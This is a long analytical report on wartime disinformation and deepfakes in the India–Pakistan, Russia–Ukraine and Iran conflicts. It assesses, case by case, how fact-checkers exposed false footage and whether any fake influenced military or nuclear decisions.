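The next morning, the port's official X account announced "heavy damage following a strike by India" and said that emergency crews were at work. Minutes later, it posted that it had been hacked. Until then, anyone who checked the account would have found the claim confirmed. At 8:40 a.m., nearly ten hours after the first post, the Karachi Port Trust announced that the port was operating normally and called the Indian coverage "completely false and baseless".

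Some people had corrected the story sooner. Sidhant Sibal, an Indian journalist, posted that there was no naval action at Karachi, and a Pakistani journalist filmed himself near the port at 5:25 a.m. X users attached a Community Note, a correction that appears under a post, to the Philadelphia clip within 40 minutes, but the original claim never got one.

The detailed checks came later. At 4:40 p.m. on 9 May, the fact-checking site BOOM published *Video From Philadelphia Viral As INS Vikrant Attack On Karachi Port* (Das, 2025). Das used a reverse image search to find a clearer copy of the video from 2 February. Alt News' *ABP Ananda shows Philadelphia plane crash scene as aftermath of INS Vikrant* used a Dunkin' Donuts sign to confirm that the location was Philadelphia. ABP Ananda replaced the picture in its online story but left the story up without a correction. Full Fact (2025) found that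 the same clip had also circulated as footage of the destruction of Lahore. Sharon, in *Fact Check*, traced other "Karachi" footage to an explosion at an Iranian port in April.

Both governments could check the claim with a call, so it was more likely to do harm by angering Pakistanis or raising Indian expectations than by misleading either government. Some people in Pakistan only found it funny. One wrote on X that, according to Indian media, Karachi had been destroyed and he had died. But the false claim described something India was prepared to do. On 11 May Vice Admiral A. N. Pramod said that Indian warships in the northern Arabian Sea had been ready to strike targets including Karachi "at a time of our choosing", though he did not say that they had attacked.

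### The game clip in an official threat

On 8 May an official Pakistani government account posted a video montage that threatened a "befitting reply" to India's strikes. ISD identified one clip as footage from the video game Arma 3. The post got 2.4 million views, and a Community Note appeared more than 20 hours later.

An official source makes false footage more credible, but this post was a threat, so an Indian official could take it seriously without believing the clip. Pakistan did attack Indian bases two days later. The clip was most likely to mislead members of the public, who might think they were watching Pakistan's forces in action. (Pakistani ministers also repeated false stories during the crisis, which is a more direct sign that fakes reached people in power.)

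Indian television also used footage from Arma 3. During its Karachi coverage, Aaj Tak showed supposedly representative pictures of drones being launched, which Alt News traced to the game. Pakistani outlets and social media users then shared the pictures as the Pakistani army firing rockets near the Line of Control, so the same footage illustrated attacks by both sides.

### The spokesman who admitted losses

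The deepfake of Pakistan's chief military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, also appeared on 8 May. Its makers altered the video and sound of genuine 2024 footage so that he seemed to say India had shot down two Pakistani JF-17 fighters. ISD reports that open-source analysts confirmed it was AI-generated. The two most popular copies, both from verified accounts, had about 825,000 and 365,000 views by 14 May, and neither had a Community Note.

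A deepfake of Trump from the previous week got a Community Note in less than a day, and every identical copy carried a "manipulated media" label. ISD suggests that Chaudhry's lower profile made the fake of him harder for users and detection software to identify. This is worrying because the most important statements in a crisis may come from generals whom few people abroad would recognise.

The video contained good news for India when the real news about aircraft was probably bad. The Stimson Center finds evidence that Pakistan shot down as many as four Indian planes on 7 May. India would neither confirm nor deny any losses, so Indian viewers had little official information to compare with the deepfake. But Pakistan's air force knew how many of its planes had come back, and India's air force had its pilots' reports and its own radar. The fake therefore had little chance of deceiving the people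 planning the next strikes.

### The radiation leak at Kirana Hills

The most alarming false story was that India had hit Kirana Hills, a suspected nuclear weapons storage site, when it struck Sargodha air base about 8 kilometres away on 10 May. The Stimson Center describes the evidence for this speculation as minimal: false reports of radiation on social media and ambiguous videos of a strike in hilly country. At least one of the videos was from 2015.

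On 12 May, India denied that it had struck Kirana Hills. Air Marshal A. K. Bharti, who directed the air force's operations, jokingly thanked a journalist for telling him that the site had a nuclear installation, then said, "We have not hit Kirana Hills, whatever is there." The denial was clear, but people who already believed the rumour could take the joke as a hint that the strike had happened.

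The next day X users shared a forged Pakistani government memo that supposedly confirmed a leak in the north of the country. Alt News' *Viral memo confirming radiation leak in Pakistan is fake* notes that the memo gave the time of the leak as "24-55 hours", misspelled "confidential" and came from a safety division with no public record. It also named a radioactive source, indium-192, that an expert told Alt News is not available in that form. The forger had probably confused it with iridium-192, which hospitals use to treat cancer. OpIndia, a right-wing Indian website, published an article about the memo but conceded that it might be fake.

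The memo said that Pakistan had informed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, but Malashenko (2025), in *Fact Check*, found no announcement of a leak on the agency's website. An IAEA spokesperson then told The Indian Express that, based on the information available to the agency, there had been "no radiation leak or release from any nuclear facility in Pakistan" (The Wire, *No radiation leak or release from any nuclear facility in Pakistan*). The agency gave the same answer to the Press Trust of India (The Week, *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan IAEA*, 2025) and a similar one to BBC Urdu (The Express Tribune, *IAEA refutes Indian media reports of radiation leak in Pakistan*, 2025).

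The Indian and IAEA denials cover different claims. The IAEA said that, as far as it knew, there had been no radiation leak, but a bomb could hit a mountainside without causing one. Bharti denied that there had been a strike, though India would have had a motive to deny one. Together, the two denials make the story very unlikely, especially as nobody has produced good evidence for it.

An opinion piece in News Arena India claims that Pakistan used the leak story to frighten Trump into seeking a ceasefire, but the dates make this hard to believe. Vance phoned Modi about the danger of escalation on the evening of 9 May, hours before India struck Sargodha, and the memo appeared three days after the ceasefire. A fake like this could do more harm during a war, when Pakistan might have to decide within hours whether India was trying to destroy its nuclear weapons, although Pakistan could check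 its own site much more easily than the public could.

The Stimson Center's account mentions false footage of a strike on a nuclear site, but none of nuclear forces moving.

### Whether a fake changed any decision

Some researchers think disinformation made the conflict much more dangerous. In *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a SIPRI policy paper, Wan (2026) writes that AI-enabled disinformation "could easily have spiralled into an extended conflict", with a direct nuclear confrontation possible. The paper cites two press articles, a commentary in The Diplomat that describes a "carnival of sensationalism" and a Times of India report that General Anil Chauhan, then India's chief of defence staff, said 15% of time during the operation went on countering fake news.

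These sources are weak support for the word "easily". A commentary on sensational media coverage is evidence that the fakes were widespread, but not that they nearly changed what either military did. The 15% figure is more interesting because it fits the theory that false footage can overload the people who have to deal with it. But its importance depends on whose time Chauhan meant. Rebuttals are part of a press officer's job, but spending 15% of intelligence analysts' time on them could have delayed a warning. The rebuttals are also a sign that the military was recognising fakes.

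AI's part in the danger is also doubtful. Wan writes that AI-generated content drove false stories on mainstream media of successes against strategic targets. But in the Karachi case, the best-documented example, the pictures Alt News traced were of a plane crash, a naval drill and an old Israeli airstrike on Gaza. AI did produce the deepfake of Chaudhry. Wan also warns that such efforts could "more successfully" obscure events in a future crisis, which suggests that they had limited success in this one.

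In SIPRI's *Nuclear risks grow as new arms race looms* (2025), researcher Matt Korda made the more careful argument that strikes on nuclear-related military sites, combined with disinformation from third parties, "risked turning a conventional conflict into a nuclear crisis". This is plausible because after a real strike near a nuclear site, a government has more reason to believe a false report of another, as the Kirana Hills rumour illustrates. But that rumour spread widely only after the fighting had stopped, so nobody had to act on it during the conflict.

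*Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War Between India and Pakistan*, a Center for the Study of Organized Hate study of 437 posts, asserts that online disinformation "fed into real-world escalation". Its summary describes how false stories spread and notes that Indian pro-government influencers openly called their own campaign "electronic warfare", but it does not name any military decision that followed from the false stories.

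The closest thing to evidence that the false coverage affected Pakistan's military is a reported phone call. Shishir Gupta, an Indian journalist with close ties to Modi's government, reported that Pakistan's director of military operations called India on the morning of 10 May and raised fears of an imminent attack on Karachi port. Indian television had announced the port's destruction a day and a half earlier, so the coverage might have made Pakistani officers more nervous. India's warships are a better explanation, though, because they really were within reach of Karachi. The Stimson Center is also unsure about the call and suggests that Gupta may have got some facts wrong. Even if the false coverage did contribute, Pakistan responded by asking India about the threat, which is safer than attacking the ships.

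There is better evidence of a civilian decision. On 10 May India's civil defence authority told broadcasters to stop using air raid siren sounds in their programmes, because people might start ignoring real ones.

None of these accounts identifies a strike, alert or troop movement caused by fake footage. This is only moderate evidence that none occurred, since both militaries keep their deliberations secret and few commanders would volunteer that a video had fooled them. But claims that false footage nearly caused a disaster are based on what could have happened.

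### Strikes, signals and outside pressure

The real attacks alone explain most of the escalation. Bharti said that India chose to strike "where it would hurt" on 10 May after relentless Pakistani drone attacks. BusinessWorld reported that Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told Reuters that the strike on Nur Khan air base, close to the capital, left Pakistan "with no option but to retaliate". Both men were describing attacks that happened, although their explanations are self-serving and Pakistan may have fired its first ballistic missile before India hit the base.

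McClafferty interviewed 30 experts, former diplomats and former military personnel from the two countries and reached a similar conclusion, that escalation was mainly deliberate, though there were also risks of accidental and inadvertent escalation. Both sides thought they could fight a limited conventional war without it becoming nuclear. Misperception still mattered, but it was mostly about motives. India saw its first strikes as a limited answer to terrorism, while Pakistan saw them as unprovoked aggression. Authenticating every video would not have settled that disagreement. The interviewees were not the leaders who made the decisions, so they may not have known about every report those leaders received.

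Official falsehoods probably caused more confusion than the viral clips. The Stimson Center concludes that Pakistan began attacking India with drones on the night of 7 May, but Pakistan's military denied it until the last night of the conflict. Pakistanis who believed the denial saw India's reply the next morning as a new and unprovoked attack. Some members of the Pakistani elite privately complained that their government should already have hit back. The denial made India look more aggressive and Pakistan's leaders weaker, which could have increased the pressure on those leaders to escalate.

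Another false claim came as the fighting reached its peak. Early on 10 May, Pakistan's actual military spokesman announced that India had fired six missiles that all landed in the Indian state of Punjab. There appears to be no evidence for this. Within an hour of the announcement, India reported Pakistani missile attacks on its air bases. In his account for the Stimson Center, Christopher Clary suggests that Pakistan may have wanted a pretext for using ballistic missiles, or may have misread signs of a coming Indian attack. If the claim was a pretext, it accompanied a decision to escalate but did not cause it.

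American officials' alarm also seems to have come from secret intelligence. On 9 May, before the heaviest strikes, they received information that led Vance to warn Modi of a high probability of "dramatic escalation". McClafferty's chronology cites a Wall Street Journal report that the intelligence suggested India had launched a BrahMos cruise missile at Pakistan. Clary considers other possibilities, including Pakistani preparations to fire missiles or a change in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear forces. Nobody outside government can be sure while the intelligence remains secret, but neither account mentions public footage as a source.

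The next morning, a nuclear signal came from official sources. Reuters reported that Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons. About three hours later, the defence minister said no meeting was scheduled. By then, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio was pressing both sides to stop, and Pakistan was trying to reach India through the military hotline. The two countries' directors of military operations agreed on the ceasefire that afternoon.

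A false belief may have helped end the fighting. In August 2026 Chauhan, by then retired, said that Pakistan sought a ceasefire because it believed its strikes on India had worked, according to Hindustan Times' *'Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting'* (2026). India had further waves of strikes planned. Chauhan has an obvious interest in making Pakistan look deluded, but Clary had similarly suggested in 2025 that Pakistan agreed to stop before it could have assessed most of the damage, and that it may have felt launching the attack was enough to restore deterrence. This fits the theory that confusion can let both sides stop. There is no evidence that Pakistan's commanders formed their belief from false footage, and the timing suggests that they simply didn't yet know what their missiles had hit.

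### Since the ceasefire

India and Pakistan clashed again in July 2026, on a much smaller scale. Indian soldiers fought a two-hour gun battle on the Line of Control in the Rajouri sector, according to a report by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, relayed by the Russian state outlet Vesti (Kunitsyna, 2026). NDTV's sources said the soldiers had stopped militants from crossing. NDTV called the battle the first major breach of the ceasefire, after several minor exchanges of fire.

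Relations have not recovered. Bhatnagar's *One year after their brief war, how close are India and Pakistan* (2026) describes continuing low trust, and Outlook India's *What India’s Post Op-Sindoor Strategy Means For Pakistan* (2026) reports that India has narrowed the scope for talks. The governments still dispute what happened in 2025. Pakistan Link's *India’s Quest for Narrative Dominance over 2025 Conflict Finds No Takers* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Pakistan's military dismissed an Indian documentary about the conflict as "cinematic perjury" and threatened a "disproportionate response" to any future attack.

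One of McClafferty's interviewees found the two countries' rival accounts of the war among its most alarming features. India believes it showed that it can strike Pakistan without starting a nuclear war, while Pakistan believes it showed that it can inflict enough losses to deter such strikes. If both act on those beliefs in the next crisis, they will start from a higher level of violence and have less time to check what they see.

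## Case reports from Russia's war in Ukraine

The Russian government made the false claim that alarmed Western governments most during its war in Ukraine, and illustrated it with old photographs. Western governments rejected the claim within a day but still had to worry about why Russia had made it.

### The Zelensky deepfake

On 16 March 2022, three weeks after the full-scale invasion began, hackers took over the news ticker of the television channel Ukraine 24. They ran messages, supposedly from Zelensky, telling Ukrainians to give up their weapons, and claimed he had fled Kyiv, according to DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022). The channel said hackers had also broken into a news website called Today, according to Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022).

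A deepfake video with much the same message appeared that day. In it, a man resembling Zelensky stood behind a podium and said he had decided to "return Donbas", the eastern region Russia was fighting for. Taran (2026) writes in *States and disinformation* that the hackers put the video on Ukraine 24's website. A pro-Kremlin Telegram channel shared a copy created only two hours earlier, according to the file's metadata, and the message then spread on the Russian social network VKontakte.

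Zelensky quickly answered the deepfake on Instagram. "We are at home and defending Ukraine," he said, and he advised Russian soldiers to lay down their own arms. *Volodymyr Zelenskyy slams 'childish' viral deepfake* (Hetzner and Kahn, 2022) describes his head placed crudely on a pale, motionless body. Ukrainians made fun of the video. Their government had already warned soldiers not to believe that the president would surrender, and Meta removed the video from Facebook and its other platforms.

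Even a better deepfake of Zelensky's surrender would have met a forewarned audience, and Zelensky could still have replied quickly by phone. Hetzner and Kahn thought that perhaps a few dozen people in the world could make a truly convincing one, but the shortage of skilled people is no longer much of an obstacle. A leader on a long flight, or in a bunker that has lost its connections, might need hours to respond. Even a fast reply doesn't convince everyone. DFRLab found Russian commenters who guessed that Zelensky had posted the surrender video himself in desperation and then changed his mind.

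### Russia's dirty bomb claim

A dirty bomb is an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactive material. It can contaminate a neighbourhood, but it does not cause a nuclear explosion.

Russian media were already accusing Ukraine of wanting a radiological weapon before the invasion. *Russian Misinformation About Ukrainian Radiological Weapons Capabilities and Intentions* (Goldenberg and Potter, 2022) traces the story to a Telegram post of 4 February 2022, with screenshots that supposedly showed Ukrainian nationalists preparing such a weapon. A Ukrainian news agency replied that the object looked like a homemade bomb with a radiation meter thrown on top, and that the text had mistakes a native speaker would be unlikely to make. Many Russian state outlets cited the post anyway. On 6 March, three Russian news agencies simultaneously published nearly identical versions of the story. Russia hardly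 raised the matter abroad, which suggested to Goldenberg and Potter that the story was meant for Russians.

Russia did take it abroad in October 2022, when its forces were losing ground. Ukraine had retaken territory in the Kharkiv region and threatened to trap about 25,000 Russian troops on the west bank of the Dnipro, near Kherson. According to *Six Days in October*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, Western leaders already feared that Russia might use a nuclear weapon, partly because of intercepted conversations within the Russian military.

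On the morning of 23 October 2022, the state news agency RIA Novosti reported that Kyiv was planning to set off a dirty bomb or a low-yield nuclear weapon on its own territory and blame Russia. It cited "credible sources in various countries, including Ukraine", as translated by Detector Media, a Ukrainian media watchdog. Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, phoned his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts the same day. Antelava wrote in *Russia's disinformation dirty bomb and spy dramas in the Arctic* that the roll-out felt highly coordinated. The United States, Britain and France called the allegation "transparently false" and warned Russia not to use it as a pretext for escalation. Clark (2022) judged that evening, in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, October 23*, that Moscow probably wanted to push Ukraine into concessions and intimidate NATO.

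On Monday Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's general staff, called his American and British counterparts. He had not spoken to the American, General Mark Milley, since May, according to AFP's *Analysts say Moscow's 'dirty bomb' claims just a diversion* (2022). Lieutenant General Igor Kirillov, who commanded Russia's radiological, chemical and biological defence troops, said that two Ukrainian organisations had instructions to build a "dirty bomb" and that the work was "in its final stage" (AFP's *Russia Claims Ukraine in 'Final Stage' of Creating 'Dirty Bomb'* (2022)). He also said that Russian forces were preparing to operate in radioactive conditions.

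These steps frightened people in Washington more than the allegation did. Hennigan (2022), writing in Time, reported new fears there that Putin was considering escalation. A senior American military official told reporters, "The Ukrainians are not building a dirty bomb," and said the United States monitored the matter daily (The Washington Times, 2022).

By early Tuesday Ukraine's army chief, Valeriy Zaluzhnyi, had told Milley that the accusation was disinformation, so Milley had heard from both sides within about a day. *Russia's "dirty bomb" disinformation, annotated* (Bunn, 2022) recounts that Russia's ambassador to the United Nations had sent a letter demanding a Security Council meeting. The Council discussed the claim behind closed doors on Tuesday. When reporters asked President Joe Biden about a possible Russian false flag operation, he said, "I don't know."

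On 26 October Putin repeated the claim himself. He also oversaw Grom, an annual exercise in which Russian forces simulated a massive nuclear strike and launched missiles from land and sea. NATO was holding its own planned nuclear exercise that week. Shoigu phoned the Indian and Chinese defence ministers, and India's minister, Rajnath Singh, told him that neither side should use nuclear or radiological weapons.

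Putin softened the message on Thursday, saying Russia had no political or military reason to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. He also urged the IAEA to inspect Ukrainian sites, according to Interfax's *IAEA inspection finds no sign of unregistered nuclear activity at facilities*. The warnings of a Ukrainian bomb stopped abruptly after Friday, when one of Russia's UN diplomats gave the last explicit one.

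The inspections came too late to guide decisions that week. Kyiv had requested them, and the IAEA announced them on 25 October (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *IAEA finds no evidence of Ukraine building a 'dirty bomb'*, 2022). They began the following Monday and finished by Thursday 3 November, covering three sites rather than the two planned, according to NDTV. Inspectors had unrestricted access to a research institute in Kyiv, an ore-processing plant and a machine-building plant in Dnipro. IAEA (2022) reported no indications of undeclared nuclear activities or materials, though laboratories still had to analyse the samples. Two weeks later the agency adopted a resolution welcoming the finding, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe.

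The result came 11 days after Shoigu's first calls. But Ukraine's invitation was already useful evidence on the third day, because a government building a bomb at those sites would have had good reason to keep inspectors out.

### The photographs offered as proof

On 24 October Russia's foreign ministry posted photographs on Twitter to support its claim about a dirty bomb in Ukraine. Deutsche Welle's *Fact check: Russia's false case for a dirty bomb in Ukraine* (2022) traced three of them with reverse image searches.

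The main picture showed clear plastic bags with a radiation symbol and the word "RADIOAKTIVNO", which the ministry presented as evidence of a bomb made with uranium-235 and plutonium-239. The word is Slovenian, and the bags held old smoke detectors. Slovenia's radioactive waste agency, ARAO, had taken the picture in 2010 to explain its work to the public. The Slovenian government's *Radioactive waste in Slovenia is stored safely* (2022) confirms this and adds that such detectors contain a radioactive source, but none of the materials the ministry had listed.

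The other two pictures were from Russia. One, supposedly of an institute in Kharkiv, showed the control room of a research reactor near St Petersburg, and Russia's atomic energy corporation had published it in 2021. The other showed a reactor presented as Ukrainian that was at the Beloyarsk nuclear power station in the Urals.

These are ordinary misattributed photographs that anyone with a search engine could expose. Drollette, introducing an article on the episode by the scholar Polina Sinovets, writes that Putin used "deepfakes and other disinformation" to promote the claim, but the pictures that Deutsche Welle traced involved no AI.

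The sloppiness strongly suggests that the ministry had no good pictures, but it is weaker evidence that Russia's leaders knew the story was false. They could have believed a mistaken intelligence report while a press officer looked for pictures to illustrate it.

### How close the episode came to war

According to the title of Sinovets's article, the campaign risked a NATO-Russia war, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists summarises her view as being that the world was near "a second Cuban Missile Crisis". According to Drollette, she argues that Putin wanted to justify in advance the possible use of a tactical nuclear weapon, and that the threat was meant to hold back Ukraine and its allies while 20,000 to 30,000 Russian troops escaped across the Dnipro. The troops did escape in November, but that could be because the threat worked or because Ukraine couldn't stop them.

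CSIS treats the episode as nuclear signalling that nobody in Washington could confidently interpret. It considers five explanations, several of which could be true together: preparation for nuclear use, a veiled threat, sincere fear of a Ukrainian bomb, a message to Russians, and a distraction. CSIS finds that preparation and sincere fear both fit much of the evidence. It considers the veiled threat a comparatively weak explanation, because Russia made no clear demands and American officials saw no unusual movements of its nuclear forces. This counts against part of Sinovets's account, because a threat meant to intimidate should be easy to recognise.

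AFP reported at the time that most analysts saw little chance that Russia could use a staged dirty bomb as a pretext for a nuclear strike. William Alberque, an arms control expert, told the agency that nuclear material "has a fingerprint" from the facilities that handled it, so nobody would blame Ukraine. But Russia may have needed a pretext that only Russians would believe.

The view that autumn 2022 was dangerous in general has better support. According to *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater*, CIA director Bill Burns later spoke of a "genuine risk" that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons. NSD reports in *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons* that George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment graded every Russian nuclear threat of the war and rated only that of September and October 2022 as urgent. But both men were judging Russia's nuclear intentions,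 and Russia would have faced disaster at Kherson even without a story about a dirty bomb.

The episode could have escalated even if no Western leader believed the photographs. If Washington had put its bombers on alert, Russians who sincerely feared a Western-backed Ukrainian plot might have read the alert as confirmation. CSIS notes that the United States responded almost entirely with statements and private diplomacy, which avoided this risk. Checks quickly established that Ukraine had no such bomb but couldn't establish why Russia said otherwise, which CSIS still considers an open question.

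### The nuclear train

Three weeks before the dirty bomb claim, a video had raised fears that Russia was moving nuclear weapons towards Ukraine. On 2 October 2022 pro-Russian Telegram channels shared footage of what they called "an ordinary railway train with military equipment" on its way to the front, according to the Kyiv Post. Konrad Muzyka, a defence analyst, linked the armoured vehicles on the train to the 12th Main Directorate, the part of Russia's defence ministry that stores and moves its nuclear weapons.

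Within days, coverage of the train shifted from armoured vehicles to nuclear warheads. The Telegraph reported that the train belonged to a "secretive nuclear division" and was going to Ukraine. Saavedra's Daily Wire article, *Russian Military Train Operated By 'Secretive Nuclear Division' Is On Its Way*, relayed this to American readers as a reported shipment of equipment for Russia's nuclear weapons programme. The Kyiv Post recalls that Western media called the train "nuclear" because it seemed to be taking nuclear weapons towards Ukraine.

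Muzyka had been much more careful. In a post quoted by the Washington Examiner, he wrote that the video did "not really" show preparations for nuclear use and was more likely a signal to the West or routine autumn training. He told CBS News he was "100% sure" that someone had released the video on purpose. TWZ's *Russia's "Nuclear Train" Is Not Necessarily What The Media Is Portraying It* pointed out that nobody had clearly established where or when the footage was filmed.

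American officials gave the video little weight. One told CBS News that the government could not independently confirm it, and a senior military official said the United States had seen nothing to make it change its nuclear posture. Laura Cooper, a senior Pentagon official, said, "I have nothing but open source data." She meant only that she had no other evidence, but Ukrainian News' *Pentagon confirms no transfer of RF nuclear weapons to border with Ukraine* made her remark sound like proof that no weapons had moved. By 5 October the White House was saying it had no indication that Russia was preparing to use nuclear weapons (Saine 2022, *Is Russia Moving Nuclear Weapons Toward Ukraine?*).

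The video seemed to show nuclear forces on the move, but it caused no known change in Western forces. The United States also monitors the nuclear forces by other means.

In 2024 users on X claimed that a video showed Putin moving nuclear weapons towards Moscow before a major military action. Snopes found that it showed missile launchers making the same trip they had made in previous Februaries. In autumn 2026 a Sky News journalist concluded from drone footage that Russia was reinforcing the occupied town of Oleshky during a humanitarian truce. Ukraine's human rights commissioner then said the equipment was clearing mines under Ukrainian supervision, according to Meduza's *Hacked emergency alert apps spread fake nuclear warnings in Russia and Ukraine* (2026).

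### The missile that landed in Poland

On 15 November 2022, during a large Russian missile attack on Ukraine, a missile killed two people in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. The Associated Press, citing a senior US intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. If Russia had attacked Poland on purpose, NATO's members would have had to consider going to war with a nuclear power. Zelensky called the strike a Russian attack on collective security and said, "We must act." Poland raised the readiness of some of its military units.

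The report was wrong, and the Associated Press withdrew it the next day. About half a day after the explosion, Biden said the missile was unlikely to have come from Russia, given its trajectory. By the following afternoon, NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, and Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, had both said it was probably a stray Ukrainian air defence missile. Zelensky at first insisted it was not Ukrainian.

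Pictures of the wreckage helped analysts identify the missile as part of an S-300, a Soviet-designed air defence system. But they could not settle the key question of where it had come from, because both Russia and Ukraine use the S-300. A NATO official told CNN that a NATO aircraft over Poland had tracked the missile on radar.

The explosion and deaths in Przewodów were real, and the error was about who had fired the missile. Leaders could wait because no second missile followed and nothing forced them to respond that night. But Disinfo Digest's *Okno bezkarności* (2026), a Polish analysis of Russian sabotage, argues that the time investigators need to identify the organisers lets Moscow shape how people interpret an incident. In this case that time was short, and Western leaders used it to calm people down.

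### The drones at Putin's residence

On 29 December 2025 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Ukraine had launched 91 drones overnight at one of Putin's residences, near Lake Valdai in the Novgorod region. Ukraine denied it. Putin told Donald Trump by phone about the supposed attack, and Trump told reporters he was "very angry". Lavrov said Russia would revise its position in the peace talks and had already chosen targets for retaliation.

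Two days later Russia's defence ministry released a night-time video of a wrecked drone lying in snow and a map of the supposed flight paths. The wreck could have come from an attack on the residence or on anything else in the region. US officials told the Wall Street Journal that the CIA had found no attempt to hit Putin or the residence, and that Ukraine had been aiming at a military target elsewhere in the area. On 4 January Trump said he did not believe the strike had happened.

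The president of a nuclear power apparently accepted a false report for a time. He got it from another president before the video existed, and he later changed his mind despite the video.

The claim could still matter in a later crisis. Boyd-Barrett's *Nuclear Escalations* treats the attack as real, describes the residence as a nuclear command centre and lists the strike among assaults on Russia's nuclear forces. Russia's published nuclear doctrine allows a nuclear response to attacks that would disrupt the country's ability to retaliate. A Russian official who believed this version of events would have a more serious grievance than one who believed that a few drones had flown near a country house.

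### State claims and viral mistakes

On 17 November 2026 an X account called Sueta posted a video of the Kerch bridge with its road arch in the water. A detection tool picked up an invisible Google watermark in the video, and Malashenko of Lead Stories found that it was AI-generated. But Ukraine had attacked the bridge that day and the day before, and its security service said the strikes had destroyed an arch and the road span beneath it. Viewers who believed the fake were therefore more or less right about the damage to the bridge.

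The clip of red lights that users linked to RAF Lakenheath, the US air base in Suffolk, had been online since at least 31 May 2026, more than five months before the suspected drone incident there (Full Fact). Someone may have relabelled it to deceive, or may have seen the old clip and assumed it was new. There is no sign in either case that a government was preparing to act on the footage.

The dirty bomb claim, by contrast, was first published by a state news agency, and ministers, generals and ambassadors repeated it within two days. Russia's armed forces said they were making preparations that matched the story. People who share an old clip by mistake often delete it once corrected, but officials kept repeating this claim after the evidence contradicted it. Bunn notes that Russia's ambassador in Washington was still making it on 8 November, five days after the IAEA published its findings.

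Sophie Williams-Dunning, a researcher at the British think tank RUSI, says that AI video campaigns give Russia a level of "plausible deniability" that its state broadcasters lack (RUSI, *The AI videos supercharging Russia's online disinformation campaigns*, 2026). Pro-war bloggers have their own reasons to fake footage. In 2026 one of them, Voin DV, used AI-altered footage to credit a Russian brigade with seizing seven settlements more than 10 kilometres beyond the front line. The Institute for the Study of War judges that the footage was probably meant to make up for the brigade's lack of real advances (*Russia is integrating AI models into its cognitive warfare campaign against Ukraine*). If Russian commanders believed such videos, they could misjudge their own front, and Ukrainian or Western fact-checkers would have little chance of preventing it.

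Overnight into 2 November 2026, unidentified hackers broke into official alert apps in Russia and Ukraine almost simultaneously. Russians received warnings that "nuclear warheads" had been launched at every region of the country, while Ukrainians were told that a nuclear alert was coming and that a Russian Oreshnik missile was on its way, Meduza reported. Unlike the two governments, civilians who received the alerts had no other way to check for a launch.

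When a government makes a false nuclear claim, the rank of the people repeating it helps indicate how seriously to take it. On 24 February 2026 Russia's foreign intelligence service accused Britain and France of considering giving Ukraine nuclear weapons, and the foreign ministry's spokeswoman added that the plans included at least a dirty bomb. Liang (2026), in *Russia Concocts Fresh Ukrainian Bomb Claims*, points out that Russia's most senior officials did not repeat the story this time and that no major military setback seemed to have prompted it. By 5 December 2026 the charge was coming from a lower-level source, the Russian state site InoSMI, which was running a translated article from an Italian outlet. The article claimed that people in Ukraine were talking about using dirty bombs made with waste from Chernobyl.

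## Case reports from the wars with Iran, 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran twice in less than nine months, and the United States took part both times. Most of the false footage from these wars supposedly shows Iran hitting back by shooting down jets or wrecking Israeli cities. Israel and the United States could check such claims against their own losses, so the footage was more likely to influence Iranians, foreign voters and the Gulf states. The rumours about Pakistan were more worrying because they involved another nuclear-armed country.

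### The two wars

The first war began on 13 June 2025, when Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed top commanders and six nuclear scientists. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel in return. On 21 June the United States struck three major nuclear sites. Iran then attacked Al Udeid, an air base in Qatar that hosts American forces. Trump announced a ceasefire on 23 June that took effect the next day, according to a chronology by Soch Fact Check (2025), a Pakistani fact-checking site. One human rights group counted more than 1,000 deaths in Iran, at least 417 of them civilians.

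The United States and Israel started the second war on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Iran retaliated against Israel and US allies in the Gulf, and the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers, closed. Pakistan mediated a ceasefire that took effect on 8 April, according to the Malaysian news agency Bernama. American and Iranian forces were fighting again by June, but the two governments reached a memorandum of understanding on 17 June (Husain 2026, *Pakistan Backs Iran's Right To Possess Ballistic Missiles During Pezeshkian Visit*).

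### The F-35s that Iran did not shoot down

Within three days of Israel's first strikes in 2025, Iranian state media reported that Iran had shot down two Israeli F-35 stealth fighters and captured a female pilot. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, found no evidence that Iran had shot down any F-35s. A photo said to show the pilot, supposedly called Sarah Ahronot, was of Daniela Figueroa, who became the Chilean navy's first female pilot in 2021, according to Full Fact's *Image doesn’t show ‘Israeli pilot captured in Iran’* (2025).

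The wreckage, like the pilot, was not real. State television aired a picture of a crashed jet with undamaged grass all around it and a Star of David in the wrong place. In an analysis for EDMO, Factnameh, an Iranian fact-checking group based in Canada, reported that a detection tool rated the picture 98% likely to be AI-generated. Another picture showed a jet half-buried in sand and badly out of proportion to the crowd around it. State television retracted the story on 10 July but blamed a "Zionist psychological operation".

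In December 2025 the head of the state broadcaster, Peyman Jebelli, gave students a different explanation. He said an official had told the broadcaster that an F-35 had crashed, and it had reported the claim. "Were we in the sky to know an F-35 had crashed?" he asked, according to Iran International, a Persian-language news channel based abroad. He also said, "Our credibility has been damaged," according to Ghana News Agency's *Iranian state broadcaster admits it made mistakes in war reporting* (2025).

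If Jebelli is right, the false report came from inside the Iranian state, and the pictures only illustrated it. The official may have lied or passed on an honest mistake by an air defence crew. An honest mistake would be more dangerous, because commanders who thought they could shoot down F-35s might overestimate how well Iran could withstand more attacks. Debunking the pictures would not have corrected that belief, which would have come from the crew's report.

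Iranian state media made a similar mistake in March 2026, when they celebrated the downing of a jet over Tehran. A few hours later Israel said that one of its F-35s had shot down an Iranian Yak-130. State outlets then deleted their posts, according to The Media Line's *State Media Mistakenly Celebrated the Downing of an Iranian Fighter Jet*.

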